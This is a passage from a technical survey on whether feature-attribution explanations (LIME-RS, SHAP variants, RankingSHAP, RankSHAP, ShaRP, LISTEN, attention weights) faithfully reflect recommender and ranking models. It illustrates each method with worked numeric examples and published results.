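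| Recommender and dataset | Constancy, 1st genre | Constancy, 5th genre | Top genre is not the film's | None of the top three is the film's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute Item-kNN, MovieLens 1M | 91% | 57% | 28% | 5% |
| Attribute Item-kNN, MovieLens Small | 88% | 56% | 24% | 2% |
| Attribute Item-kNN, Yahoo! Movies | 92% | 58% | 36% | 5% |
| VSM, MovieLens 1M | 89% | 78% | 54% | 11% |
| VSM, MovieLens Small | 95% | 80% | 44% | 4% |
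| VSM, Yahoo! Movies | 97% | 91% | 10% | 0.2% |

The top genre is fairly repeatable in every case, but for Attribute Item-kNN the lower positions are not. A repeatable explanation can still be wrong. For the VSM on MovieLens 1M, the usual top genre came up in 89 per cent of runs, yet in more than half of all explanations the top genre was one the film did not have. The last column looks better partly because three genres are more likely to include a match than one, and MovieLens has only 18 genres.

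Adherence compares the explanation with the film's description, not with the model, so it does not test faithfulness either. A mismatch reveals a bad reason, because a genre that the film lacks cannot be a property of the film that raised its score. A match reveals much less, since the genre may not have affected the score. A developer could get perfect adherence by deleting from the explanation every genre that the film lacks, without learning anything more about the recommender. On all three datasets, recommending the most popular films predicted users' choices better than either recommender did, so the exact percentages may not carry over to modern systems.

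### Good fit and the right reasons

Chanson and colleagues tested LIME-RS more directly, on a recommender they had written to score a film for a user as a weighted sum of that user's ratings for ten other films. LIME-RS had to find those ten among 9,724 candidates and found none. Random picks from the films the user had rated found 5 per cent of the ten, and LIRE found 21 per cent. LIME-RS failed because it varied the film being scored and kept the user fixed, while the rule depended only on the user's ratings. Every sample therefore had the same score, which a surrogate can reproduce perfectly while naming ten irrelevant films.

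A surrogate can also find most of the right films while predicting the scores badly. In *Pairwise loss regularization for recommendations explanation* (2023), Chanson, Labroche and colleagues trained a version of LIRE to reproduce the order of the recommender's scores instead of their values. It found 81 per cent of the films in a rule of the same kind, but missed the scores by 6.67 on average. When they added a small penalty for errors in the scores, the average error fell to 0.08 and the share of films found barely changed, at 79 per cent. The rule was again a weighted sum, so these shares may not hold for other kinds of rule.

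Two different models can have the same local surrogate, even when it fits both perfectly. Suppose a second insurer's model predicts a cost of €200 + €5 · (age − 55) at every age. Between 55 and 65 it gives the same predictions as the first insurer's model, so a narrow surrogate for the 60-year-old has a coefficient of €5 a year for both. For a 30-year-old, the first model predicts €700 and the second €75. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists as a drawback of LIME that the local approximation can be very different from the network it imitates. A developer can also build a harmful model whose surrogate explanations look innocuous.

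A surrogate that matches the model's outputs throughout the neighbourhood may still compute them differently, just as the three programs use different steps to check whether a customer has bought both A and B. In *Exploring post-hoc agnostic models for explainable cooking recipe recommendations*, Yera, Alzahrani and Martínez (2022) accept that post-hoc explanations do not precisely reflect the recommender's computation, but write that they commonly give users plausible and valuable information. In *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira use simple recommendation algorithms to explain why an item may suit the user, without trying to explain the complex model's latent factors.

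LIME-RS's use of real items creates a further ambiguity. Suppose every superhero film in a catalogue comes from one studio and that studio makes nothing else. One recommender raises the scores of superhero films, and another raises the scores of that studio's films. Each film in the catalogue gets the same score from both recommenders, so LIME-RS fits the same surrogate to both. If the surrogate's features include genre but not studio, the explanation attributes the higher scores to genre in both cases. An auditor could distinguish the recommenders by running both on an invented superhero film from another studio, but LIME-RS avoids such artificial inputs.

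## Shapley values as a division of a model's score

Many engineers trust Shapley values more than LIME's coefficients because Shapley values and the model's average output always add up to the score being explained, while LIME's coefficients need not. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its players according to how much each contributes. To explain a model, researchers treat the features as the players and the model's output as the earnings.

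### The formula and its axioms

The calculation needs a value function v, which gives the output to expect from the model when only the features in a set S are known. With n features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S, so the formula averages i's marginal contribution over all orderings.

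Suppose an insurer's model adds €60 to the expected cost of drivers under 25 with a powerful car, and €30 for parking on the street. A driver meets all three conditions, and a feature missing from a set counts as a condition not met. Age adds €60 to any set that already includes the car, and nothing to other sets. The set with only the car has a weight of 1/6, and the set with the car and parking has a weight of 1/3, so age gets 60/6 + 60/3 = €30. The car and parking also get €30 each.

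Shapley values satisfy four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between v with all features known and v with none known.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every set get equal values.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets 0.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those two.

No other formula satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used a version of this uniqueness result to justify SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). But the axioms apply to a given v, which someone must first choose. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several published choices that give very different results, and argue that these differences make the uniqueness result meaningless.

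People seem to find the division natural. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 people a small model that gives a high disease risk only to patients with both a fever and a cough. When asked to divide the 60 extra points of risk between the two symptoms, they most often chose the equal split that Shapley values give. This is evidence that the division is plausible to people, but it doesn't establish whether the division is faithful to the model.

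### How software estimates the values

Twenty features form more than a million sets, so exact calculation from the formula soon becomes impractical. KernelSHAP estimates the values in nearly the same way as LIME, but it has no limit on the number of coefficients and weights the variants differently. With M components, of which k are switched on, a variant's weight is

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

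where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of M. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights and every variant included, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

For a history of five purchases, a variant with one or four purchases has a weight of 0.2, and a variant with two or three has a weight of 0.067. LIME would give the variant with one purchase much less weight than the variant with four, because it is further from the original. For the empty and the full history, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite and the surrogate must match the model exactly on both.

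The recommender scores a headlamp 0.80 for a customer with a tent, a stove or both. LIME's surrogate with equal weights predicted 1.00 for a customer with both. KernelSHAP's surrogate assigns 0.40 to the tent and 0.40 to the stove, so it correctly predicts 0.80 for that customer. For a customer with only a tent, it predicts 0.40, half the model's score.

TreeSHAP works on models built from decision trees, where many sets of features lead to the same leaf. It goes through each tree once and tracks what share of the sets reaches each leaf, so the computing time grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with every added feature. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

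GradientSHAP exploits the gradients of a neural network, which are the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. It samples points on straight lines from background examples X to the input x, and so estimates

E[(xⱼ − Xⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (X + α(x − X)) dα]

This is an average of integrated gradients, a related method of dividing a score. The parts add up to the right total but are generally not Shapley values. For example, the cube of x₁ + x₂ is 216 for an input of (5, 1). With a background of zeros, Sundararajan and Najmi divide this into 180 and 36 using integrated gradients, and into 170 and 46 using Shapley values.

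### Two meanings of "absent"

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so v has to average over values that the absent features might have had. The interventional, or marginal, version draws those values from the background data without regard to the known features. The conditional, or observational, version draws them only from cases that match the known features.

Suppose an insurer uses the formula f = 10·x₁, which adds €10 to the premium of a driver who parks on the street (x₁ = 1). The records also show whether the driver's home lacks a garage (x₂ = 1), but the formula does not use this. Half of the customers park on the street, and they are exactly the customers without a garage, so x₂ always equals x₁. For a driver with the input (1, 1), the two versions of v are:

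| Known features | Replacing the others independently | Conditioning on the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| x₁ only | 10 | 10 |
| x₂ only | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

With independent replacement, x₁ adds 5 whether it comes first or second and x₂ never adds anything, so the Shapley values are (5, 0). With conditioning, knowing that the driver has no garage is enough to infer the street parking, so whichever feature comes first adds 5 and the other adds 0. The values are then (2.5, 2.5).

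Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional averages. Because these are hard to estimate, they then assumed that features are independent, so KernelSHAP replaces features independently of the ones it keeps. In *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, Richman and Wüthrich (2023) train a neural network to estimate the conditional version. They note that, outside tree models, most users compute the version that assumes independence.

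### The dispute over correlated features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that KernelSHAP's approximation was right and the definition it approximates was wrong, because a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between parking and garages in the world. To find the effect of one input, an analyst should set that input and let the others vary as they usually do. Learning that a driver has no garage changes what the insurer should believe about the parking, but changing the garage field in the model's input does not change where the car is parked.

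Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional Shapley values may credit a feature the model ignores. If a regulator forbids the use of that feature, the credit may wrongly suggest a violation. In their test on diabetes records, a linear model used three of ten features, but the conditional values also credited the other seven. When data are so sparse that no other record shares any of a patient's exact values, knowing one feature identifies the patient, so all features get equal credit whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which fills in absent features from a single baseline input that the user must choose, and they prove that it alone satisfies a set of axioms about the model itself.

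Independent replacement has its own fault, because it runs the model on impossible inputs. In the parking example, it computes a premium for a driver who parks on the street and has a garage. This does no harm with f = 10·x₁. But suppose training had produced 1,010·x₁ − 1,000·x₂, which gives every real customer the same premium as before. The Shapley values are now €505 and −€500. They describe the coefficients correctly, but no real customer's premium changes by such amounts. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that such values depend on how a model behaves on inputs it has learned little about.

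The conditional values are (2.5, 2.5) for both formulas, and also for 10·x₂. Conditioning uses only inputs that occur, so it cannot distinguish models that agree on every real customer, and an auditor cannot use it to find out which field the software reads. Its results also depend on which features the analyst lists. If the records contain a third copy of the same information, each feature's value falls from 2.5 to 1.67 although the model has not changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different figures.

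Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then replaced each applicant's features with average values, in order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the order came from the interventional version. The test favours that version by design. In a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is the change the test measures.

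In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values found more of the 40 than interventional values did, because they spread credit over correlated genes that the model had left out. Faithfulness concerns the model, so interventional values are usually the better choice, and Chen and colleagues recommend them for most explanations. Conditional values reflect correlations in the data, which can suggest where to look for causes but do not establish them.

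Treating correlated features as a single feature can avoid the dispute. The parking and the garage together get 5 under both definitions, although the combined value no longer shows which field the model uses. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate attributions fail even for very simple functions of one correlated group, and recommends grouped attributions instead.

Correlation also makes feature rankings unstable when engineers retrain a model. The formulas 10·x₁ and 10·x₂ are equally accurate, so training may produce either. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one formula and x₂ first for the other, so it can change with each retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of correlated features can be both faithful and stable.

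### Objections that apply to both versions

The two versions agree when features are independent, but Shapley values can still mislead. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the output is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the output is a hotel's score in a search ranking and x is its standardized price. The average score is 0 and the score at x = 1 is 2, so the price's Shapley value is +2. The score is at its maximum there and a higher price would lower it, but the owner might conclude from the positive value that a higher price would improve the ranking.

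Models that multiply features cause a different difficulty. If the output is x₁·x₂ and the features are independent with an average of 0, each gets half of the output, even when one is 10 and the other is 0.1. Kumar and colleagues trace such results to the linearity axiom, which suits additive models. Without that axiom, Shapley values would not be the only way to divide the score that satisfies the remaining axioms.

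*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compare Shapley values with logical rules. Both call a feature relevant if it belongs to some irreducible rule, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the output but would not if any value were removed. Suppose a fraud check flags any claim that is large or late, and each condition holds independently for half of all claims. For a large claim made on time, size alone guarantees the flag, so timing is irrelevant. But timing still gets a Shapley value of −1/8, while size gets 3/8. The second paper proves that an irrelevant feature can get a larger value than a relevant one.

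Whether this objection holds depends on what the explanation is for. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as two equally valid kinds of ground truth, one averaging over many inputs and the other describing a single input. The −1/8 is correct as a statement that the check flags punctual claims less often than others, and would be wrong only as a statement that this claim's flag depended on timing. *Null importance* (2026) likewise finds that the choice of definition of relevance often matters more than the choice of algorithm for estimating it.

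### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the background data, which is the efficiency axiom applied to a model. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP as usually computed.

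The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a limited distance from its present value, for instance whether it rises or falls. It makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the background data include values outside the range in question.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. It has to include models that follow any behaviour the user wants to test for inside the range, and that consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.

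Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule correctly identifies each rising model with a probability of at least 80 per cent, it correctly identifies some falling models with a probability of at most 20 per cent. By the theorem, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, where both are worst cases over all models in the class.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but get the same attribution. Suppose two insurers' models predict a cost of €300 for a driver who covers 12,000 km a year, and €230 for the single background driver, who covers 5,000 km. One model's prediction rises by €0.01 per kilometre throughout. The other model's prediction rises from €230 to €310 at 11,000 km and then falls by €0.01 per kilometre. Both explanations attribute +€70 to mileage. Driving 500 km less would lower the first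 prediction by €5 and raise the second by €5.

The theorem is about the worst case, and typical models could be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined averages. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets, and tested whether attributions showed which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

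The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says it proves that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It does not apply when the model is known to be linear, and extra knowledge about the data or the training may also help. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer. The +€70 is also correct as a comparison with the background driver, but the theorem rules out using it, without further information, to predict what happens near 12,000 km.

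Users can often answer such questions by running the model directly, in this case at 11,500 km. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false alarms and a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The test requires a known limit on how fast the model's output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

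### What the efficiency axiom guarantees

Efficiency guarantees that the values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. In the parking example that difference is €5, and (5, 0), (2.5, 2.5) and (505, −500) all add up to it. A correct total therefore does not show that the division is faithful. It also does not show that KernelSHAP used enough samples, because the method forces the total to be correct.

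Purchase histories of zeros and ones fall outside the impossibility theorem as stated, but the same ambiguity occurs there. Three recommenders can give a headlamp a score of 0.80 for a customer with a tent and a stove, and 0 for an empty history:

| Rule for the headlamp's score | Shapley values of tent and stove | Score after deleting the tent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 for each item | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.40 |
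| 0.80 for either item | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 only for both items | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0 |

The values are exact and satisfy all four axioms in every row, but a customer who reads that the tent contributed 0.40 cannot tell whether the recommendation would still have been made without it.

Shapley values also divide only the quantity that v measures. Values for an item's score do not explain its position in a list, so RankingSHAP defines v by the order of the whole list. For insurers, mSHAP combines the values for the predicted number of claims with those for their predicted size to get values for the expected cost. If a pricing rule then caps the premium, these values no longer add up to the price.

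Agreement with other attribution methods does not establish faithfulness either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 116 internal features of the language model GPT-2. They explained that network with SHAP and two gradient-based methods, then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured the effects on its output. The methods' feature rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. SHAP's ranking correlated with the size of the measured effects at only 0.28, and the signs of its attributions did not reliably match the direction of those effects. Part of the gap may arise because SHAP explained the small network, while they measured effects on GPT-2.

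## Explaining the order of a list

A seller who asks why a product came third is asking about its position, which depends on the other products' scores as well as its own. Shapley values for the product's score can therefore give most of the credit to a feature that has no effect on the order.

### Important to every score and to no position

Suppose a shop's search ranker gives a running shoe 5 points for being in stock, plus twice its title match, plus its review rating. The match and the rating both run from 0 to 1. A search finds three shoes:

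| Shoe | In stock | Title match | Review rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 7.3 |
| B | Yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| C | Yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6.6 |

If half the shoes in the background data are in stock and the other two features average 0.5, being in stock has a Shapley value of +2.5 for each shoe. No other feature has a value above 0.8. But all three shoes get the same 5 points for being in stock, so removing those points would not change the order. Shoe A ranks first because of its title match, and would rank last if the ranker ignored that feature.

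A pointwise explanation covers one item's score, and a listwise explanation covers the order of the whole list. Listwise methods need a number for how much an order has changed, and many use Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders. If the ranker used only the review ratings, the order would be B, C, A. One of the three pairs would keep its order and two would reverse, so τ would be −1/3.

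### Fitting a surrogate to a ranking

LIME fits a weighted sum to a model's scores for altered inputs. Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022), in *Rank-LIME*, fit the weighted sum to the model's rankings instead. Their method alters the words in a query and its candidate documents, and runs the ranker on the altered versions. It then chooses one weight per word to approximate the ranker's order when the documents are sorted by their weighted sums.

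LIME's squared error does not apply to orders, and τ is hard to optimise because it changes in jumps: a small change in the weights usually leaves the order as it was, which gives the fitting procedure no direction in which to adjust them. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four smooth substitutes. The best one approximates normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure of ranking quality. In its simplest form, NDCG divides each document's relevance by log₂(1 + position), so that mistakes near the top lower the score most, then adds up the results and divides by the highest total that any order could reach.

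Rank-LIME changes words according to their correlations in 1,000 training documents to limit off-distribution inputs. Changing groups of words together instead of one word at a time raised the surrogate's fit from 0.43 to 0.49 but took about 50% longer.

That fit is the τ between the ranker's order and the order rebuilt from the explanation's weighted sums. On 50 web searches with ten documents each, Rank-LIME reached 0.47 for a ranker based on the language model BERT. The best alternative, which combined LIME explanations of pairs of documents, reached 0.42, and random weights reached 0.19. A τ of 0.47 means that the explanation puts about 33 of the 45 pairs of documents in a list in the same order as the ranker. For BM25, an older formula based on word counts, Rank-LIME reached 0.61.

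### Masking a feature in every candidate

Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, use Shapley values instead of a surrogate fitted to the order. For each sample, RankingSHAP takes four steps:

1. It picks a random set of features to keep, and one example from the background data.
2. In every candidate, it overwrites all other features with the values from that example.
3. It runs the ranker on the altered candidates.
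4. It computes τ between the new order and the original one.

The average τ for a set of features is then the value function in the Shapley formula, so existing SHAP software can compute the feature attributions.

For the three shoes, keeping only the title match gives a τ of 1, and keeping only the review rating gives −1/3. Keeping both gives 1. Keeping neither ties all the scores, which gives 0 if ties count as neither agreement nor disagreement. Stock never changes the result, so its value is 0. The title match raises τ by 1 when added before the rating and by 4/3 when added after, so its value is the average, 7/6. The rating's value is −1/6, because on its own it would put shoe A last.

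Stock drops out of the explanation because RankingSHAP overwrites it with the same value for every shoe. Marking only shoe A as out of stock would send it to the bottom of the list, but that measures the effect of shoe A selling out, which is a different question.

### A hiring model with a known rule

Heuss and colleagues tested RankingSHAP on a hiring model whose rule they had written. The model adds up a candidate's skills, experience and grade, after converting grades from different countries to a common scale. It multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate does not meet the job's minimum requirements, and by 0.7 if the candidate attended a university that the model is biased against. Graduates of another university, which the model favours, are exempt from the penalty for missing requirements.

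In one search, all three candidates meet the requirements, and the rule gives them scores of 2.37, 2.18 and 1.67. Changing the requirements field to "no" for all of them would lower the scores to 0.24, 0.22 and 0.17 and leave the order unchanged. RankingSHAP gives the field a value near zero. Pointwise SHAP still gives it the highest importance of any feature, because changing it to "no" would cut each score by 90 per cent.

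Another search includes a strong candidate from the disfavoured university, whom the penalty moves from first place to third. RankingSHAP gave the university feature a higher value than in the same search without this candidate, but pointwise SHAP did not. Both methods gave the feature a high value when a graduate of the favoured university ranked first without meeting the requirements.

The test covers only five searches, each with three or four candidates. The researchers estimated how important each feature should be by reading the rule, so they could check the explanations only against rough expectations. Some of the masked inputs are also impossible. For example, in a search with international candidates, RankingSHAP can combine a Dutch grade of 8 out of 10 with a university where the best grade is 4.

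A value near zero applies only to the list that RankingSHAP explained. The hiring model would still rank any candidate who lacked the requirements lower. An auditor checking whether a ranker uses applicants' sex needs lists that include both men and women, because a list of only women will give sex a value of zero whatever the ranker does.

### A benchmark with a circular ground truth

Heuss and colleagues also compared methods on two public search datasets, MSLR-10k with 136 features per document and MQ2008 with 46. They estimated a "ground truth" importance for every feature, then measured how many places off each method ranked the three most important ones.

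| Method | Average error in places, MSLR-10k | Average error in places, MQ2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.9 | 21.1 |
| Pointwise SHAP | 24.1 | 2.7 |
| Pointwise LIME | 13.4 | 10.9 |
| Rank-LIME (mean) | 13.2 | 1.2 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The pointwise rows average the attributions for the five highest-ranked documents. On MSLR-10k, pointwise SHAP typically ranked a feature that belonged in the top three around 25th.

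RankingSHAP's near-perfect result is circular. The ground truth is the average change in τ when a feature joins a random set of other features, which is the same quantity RankingSHAP estimates. Heuss and colleagues computed the ground truth with a different sampling method and 65,536 samples, and ran RankingSHAP with the software's default settings. The benchmark therefore shows that RankingSHAP estimates its target accurately, but not that the target is the right one. If they had used a finely sampled version of pointwise SHAP as the ground truth, pointwise SHAP would probably have scored best.

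Rank-LIME's error of 13.2 places is also hard to interpret. The researchers' reimplementation altered each document separately, so it estimated a different quantity. Some of the error may come from that difference rather than from poor estimation.

Heuss and colleagues advise caution because the exact ground truth may be impossible to compute. But computing it exactly would not remove the circularity. The target itself is also open to doubt, because τ treats a swap between positions 1 and 2 the same as a swap between positions 99 and 100, which few searchers would ever see.

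Even for its own target, RankingSHAP is accurate only for the top-ranked features. Across all 136 features of MSLR-10k, its average error was 26.4 places, compared with 45.3 for random attributions. Many of those features probably have attribution values so close to zero that their order is almost arbitrary.

### Rebuilding the order from the explanation

Two of Rank-LIME's developers later tested RankingSHAP against a new method of their own. Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, also compute Shapley values for a list, but they use NDCG in place of τ and take each document's relevance from the ranker's own scores. They rebuilt the order from each method's seven most important words, on 250 searches from each of two datasets. For a BERT ranker on web searches, the τ between the rebuilt and original orders was:

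| Method | 10 documents | 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.39 |

RankingSHAP beat Rank-LIME for every ranker, dataset and list length tested. This supports Heuss and colleagues' ordering of the two methods without using their ground truth. RankSHAP's lead is weaker evidence because its developers ran the comparison.

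The test can also fail a correct explanation. Suppose a shop sorts products by price alone, from cheapest to most expensive. RankingSHAP correctly gives the price a value of 1 and everything else 0. The test multiplies each product's price by 1 and sorts by the result, highest first, which puts the most expensive product on top and gives a τ of −1, the worst possible result. RankingSHAP and RankSHAP measure how much a feature matters to the order, not whether a higher value moves an item up or down. The problem is probably smaller in the published test, where the features were words and a matching word usually raises a document's score.

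Rebuilding the order also cannot detect the error in the shoe example. Stock is the same for all three shoes, so an explanation can give it any weight without changing the rebuilt order.

In *Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström give a further reason to distrust such tests. They compared five pointwise methods on a ranker made of many decision trees. One of their metrics multiplies the attributions by a document's feature values and compares the total with the ranker's score. Random attributions did best on this metric on two of three datasets, so it is not a reliable measure of faithfulness. The researchers also used deletion tests and several other metrics, and found no method that was consistently faithful across metrics and datasets.

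The RankSHAP paper also criticises RankingSHAP for violating the Shapley axioms, including efficiency, whereas Heuss and colleagues write that RankingSHAP inherits them. The two papers apply the axioms to different quantities. Chowdhury and colleagues require the values to add up to a difference in ranking quality, such as NDCG, while RankingSHAP's values add up to a difference in τ. In the three-shoe example, its values are 0, 7/6 and −1/6. They add up to 1, because τ is 1 with all features and 0 with none. The axioms hold for τ, so they cannot be used to decide which quantity an explanation should divide.

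Chowdhury and colleagues also asked 30 people to order five passages using a bar chart of the attributions. The average τ between their order and the ranker's was 0.56 for RankSHAP, 0.52 for RankingSHAP and 0.47 for Rank-LIME. It was 0.23 for random charts, probably because people could partly guess the order from the passages.

### Features that are enough to reproduce the order

Singh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models*, avoid rebuilding the order from weights by running the ranker itself on the features that an explanation names. They define two measures:

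validity = τ(order using only the named features, original order)

completeness = −τ(order without the named features, original order)

Validity and completeness are ranking versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, except that high values are good for both. For the three shoes, an explanation that names only the title match has a validity of 1 and a completeness of 1/3.

Singh and colleagues' method builds an explanation by repeatedly adding the feature that most strengthens the original order, concentrating on pairs of documents that the features already chosen don't clearly separate. For one ranker on MQ2008, five features chosen this way had an average validity of 0.62, compared with 0.38 for the five features with the highest SHAP values for the top document and 0.24 for five random features. For one search, the method's five features reproduced the order perfectly, while SHAP's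 reached 0.27. SHAP's five features all measured how well the text matched the search. Singh and colleagues' method chose only two of these, and its other three included PageRank, which is based on links to a page.

The method selects features for their effect on the order, so its high validity is not independent evidence, and neither are LXR's results on deletion metrics. Its completeness for the same ranker was only −0.62, meaning that without the five features the ranker still produced an order with a τ of 0.62, because other features carried much of the same information. The five features were therefore enough to produce roughly this order but not necessary for it.

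On MSLR-10k, the same kind of explanation reached a validity of only 0.11. Even the best sets of three features, found by exhaustive search, reached about 0.3, so a list of three features cannot closely reproduce the order there.

### Explaining one item's position

Sellers and job applicants usually want to know the reason for one position in the list. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values for an item's rank by changing that item's features and leaving its competitors unchanged. It can also explain why an item does or doesn't make the top ten, or why it ranks above a particular rival.

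The researchers applied it to CSRankings, which orders 189 US computer science departments by their publications in four areas. Texas A&M is 34th. Interdisciplinary research contributes most to its score and theory lowers it, but systems research contributes most to its rank. Starting from the middle of the list, at about 94.5, systems moves the department up 20.8 places, artificial intelligence 19.5, interdisciplinary research 18.7 and theory 2.0. The explanations differ because a higher score improves a department's rank only if it overtakes another department. Where many scores are close together, a small increase can move a department up many places.

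Pliatsika and colleagues conclude that Texas A&M should prioritise systems research if it wants a better rank. The Shapley values do not show how a few more papers would change that rank, but the ranking formula is public, so the department could add hypothetical papers to its record and recalculate.

ShaRP's reported fidelity of 1.00 is weak evidence of faithfulness because it only measures whether the contributions add up to the actual rank, which the efficiency axiom requires.

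An earlier method, LISTEN, explains positions similarly but without Shapley values. *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, which was developed for Blendle, a Dutch service that sells individual newspaper articles. LISTEN changes one feature of one article, reranks the list and measures how much the order changes, giving more weight to changes near the top. It repeats this for several values of each feature and reports the features that change the order most.

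One test of LISTEN used a known scoring rule, 0.2x₀ + 0.3x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₂ can only vary between 0.6 and 1. The top article scores 1.0, and x₂ contributes half of that. Lowering x₂ to 0.6 still leaves the article in first place with 0.8, whereas lowering x₁ to 0 drops it to second with 0.7. LISTEN correctly identified x₁ as the most important feature for the article's rank. When it tried only a small selection of values to save time, it sometimes identified the wrong feature for the second article, where two features mattered almost equally.

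LISTEN changes one feature at a time because Blendle designed its ranker's features to be independent. In other rankers, LISTEN could miss the importance of features that can substitute for each other.

LISTEN took about 30 seconds per article, so ter Hoeve and colleagues trained a neural network, Q-LISTEN, to imitate its explanations in about a millisecond. Q-LISTEN matched LISTEN 98.7 per cent of the time. This measures agreement with LISTEN, not with the recommender, so Q-LISTEN also reproduces any mistakes LISTEN makes.

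Blendle ran a two-week test on users who received personalised selections. Half saw reasons from Q-LISTEN, and half saw reasons from hand-written rules, such as "because you follow" a newspaper, which did not necessarily reflect why the recommender had chosen the article. Users opened an article within two minutes of seeing a reason 11.6 per cent of the time with Q-LISTEN and 12.1 per cent with the hand-written rules, and none of the differences in reading behaviour was statistically significant. Blendle could therefore switch to Q-LISTEN without losing readers, but it could not tell from reading behaviour which reasons were faithful.

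## Attention weights as an explanation

Rank-LIME, RankingSHAP and ShaRP run a model many times to explain one ranking. Attention weights, which people also display as explanations, need only a single run. Baumhauer (2021), in *Is attention explanation?*, a dissertation on recommenders, gives two reasons for their appeal. They require no extra computation, because the model already needs them for its prediction, and they are part of the model itself, so an explanation built from them can seem faithful by construction.

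### Queries, keys and values

Attention is the main component of the transformer, a type of network first developed for language. SASRec and BERT4Rec, the two recommenders in Baumhauer's study, are transformers that predict a person's next item from the sequence of earlier ones. They represent each past item as a vector, a learned list of numbers, and add another vector for its position. Multiplying the result by three learned matrices gives each item a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much of each value the network uses.

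To compute the output at one position, the network takes three steps:

1. It multiplies that position's query q with the key kⱼ of each item j, number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by √d, where d is the length of the vectors.
2. It turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax.
3. It multiplies each item's value vⱼ by the item's weight and adds up the results.

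In symbols:

αⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

output = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

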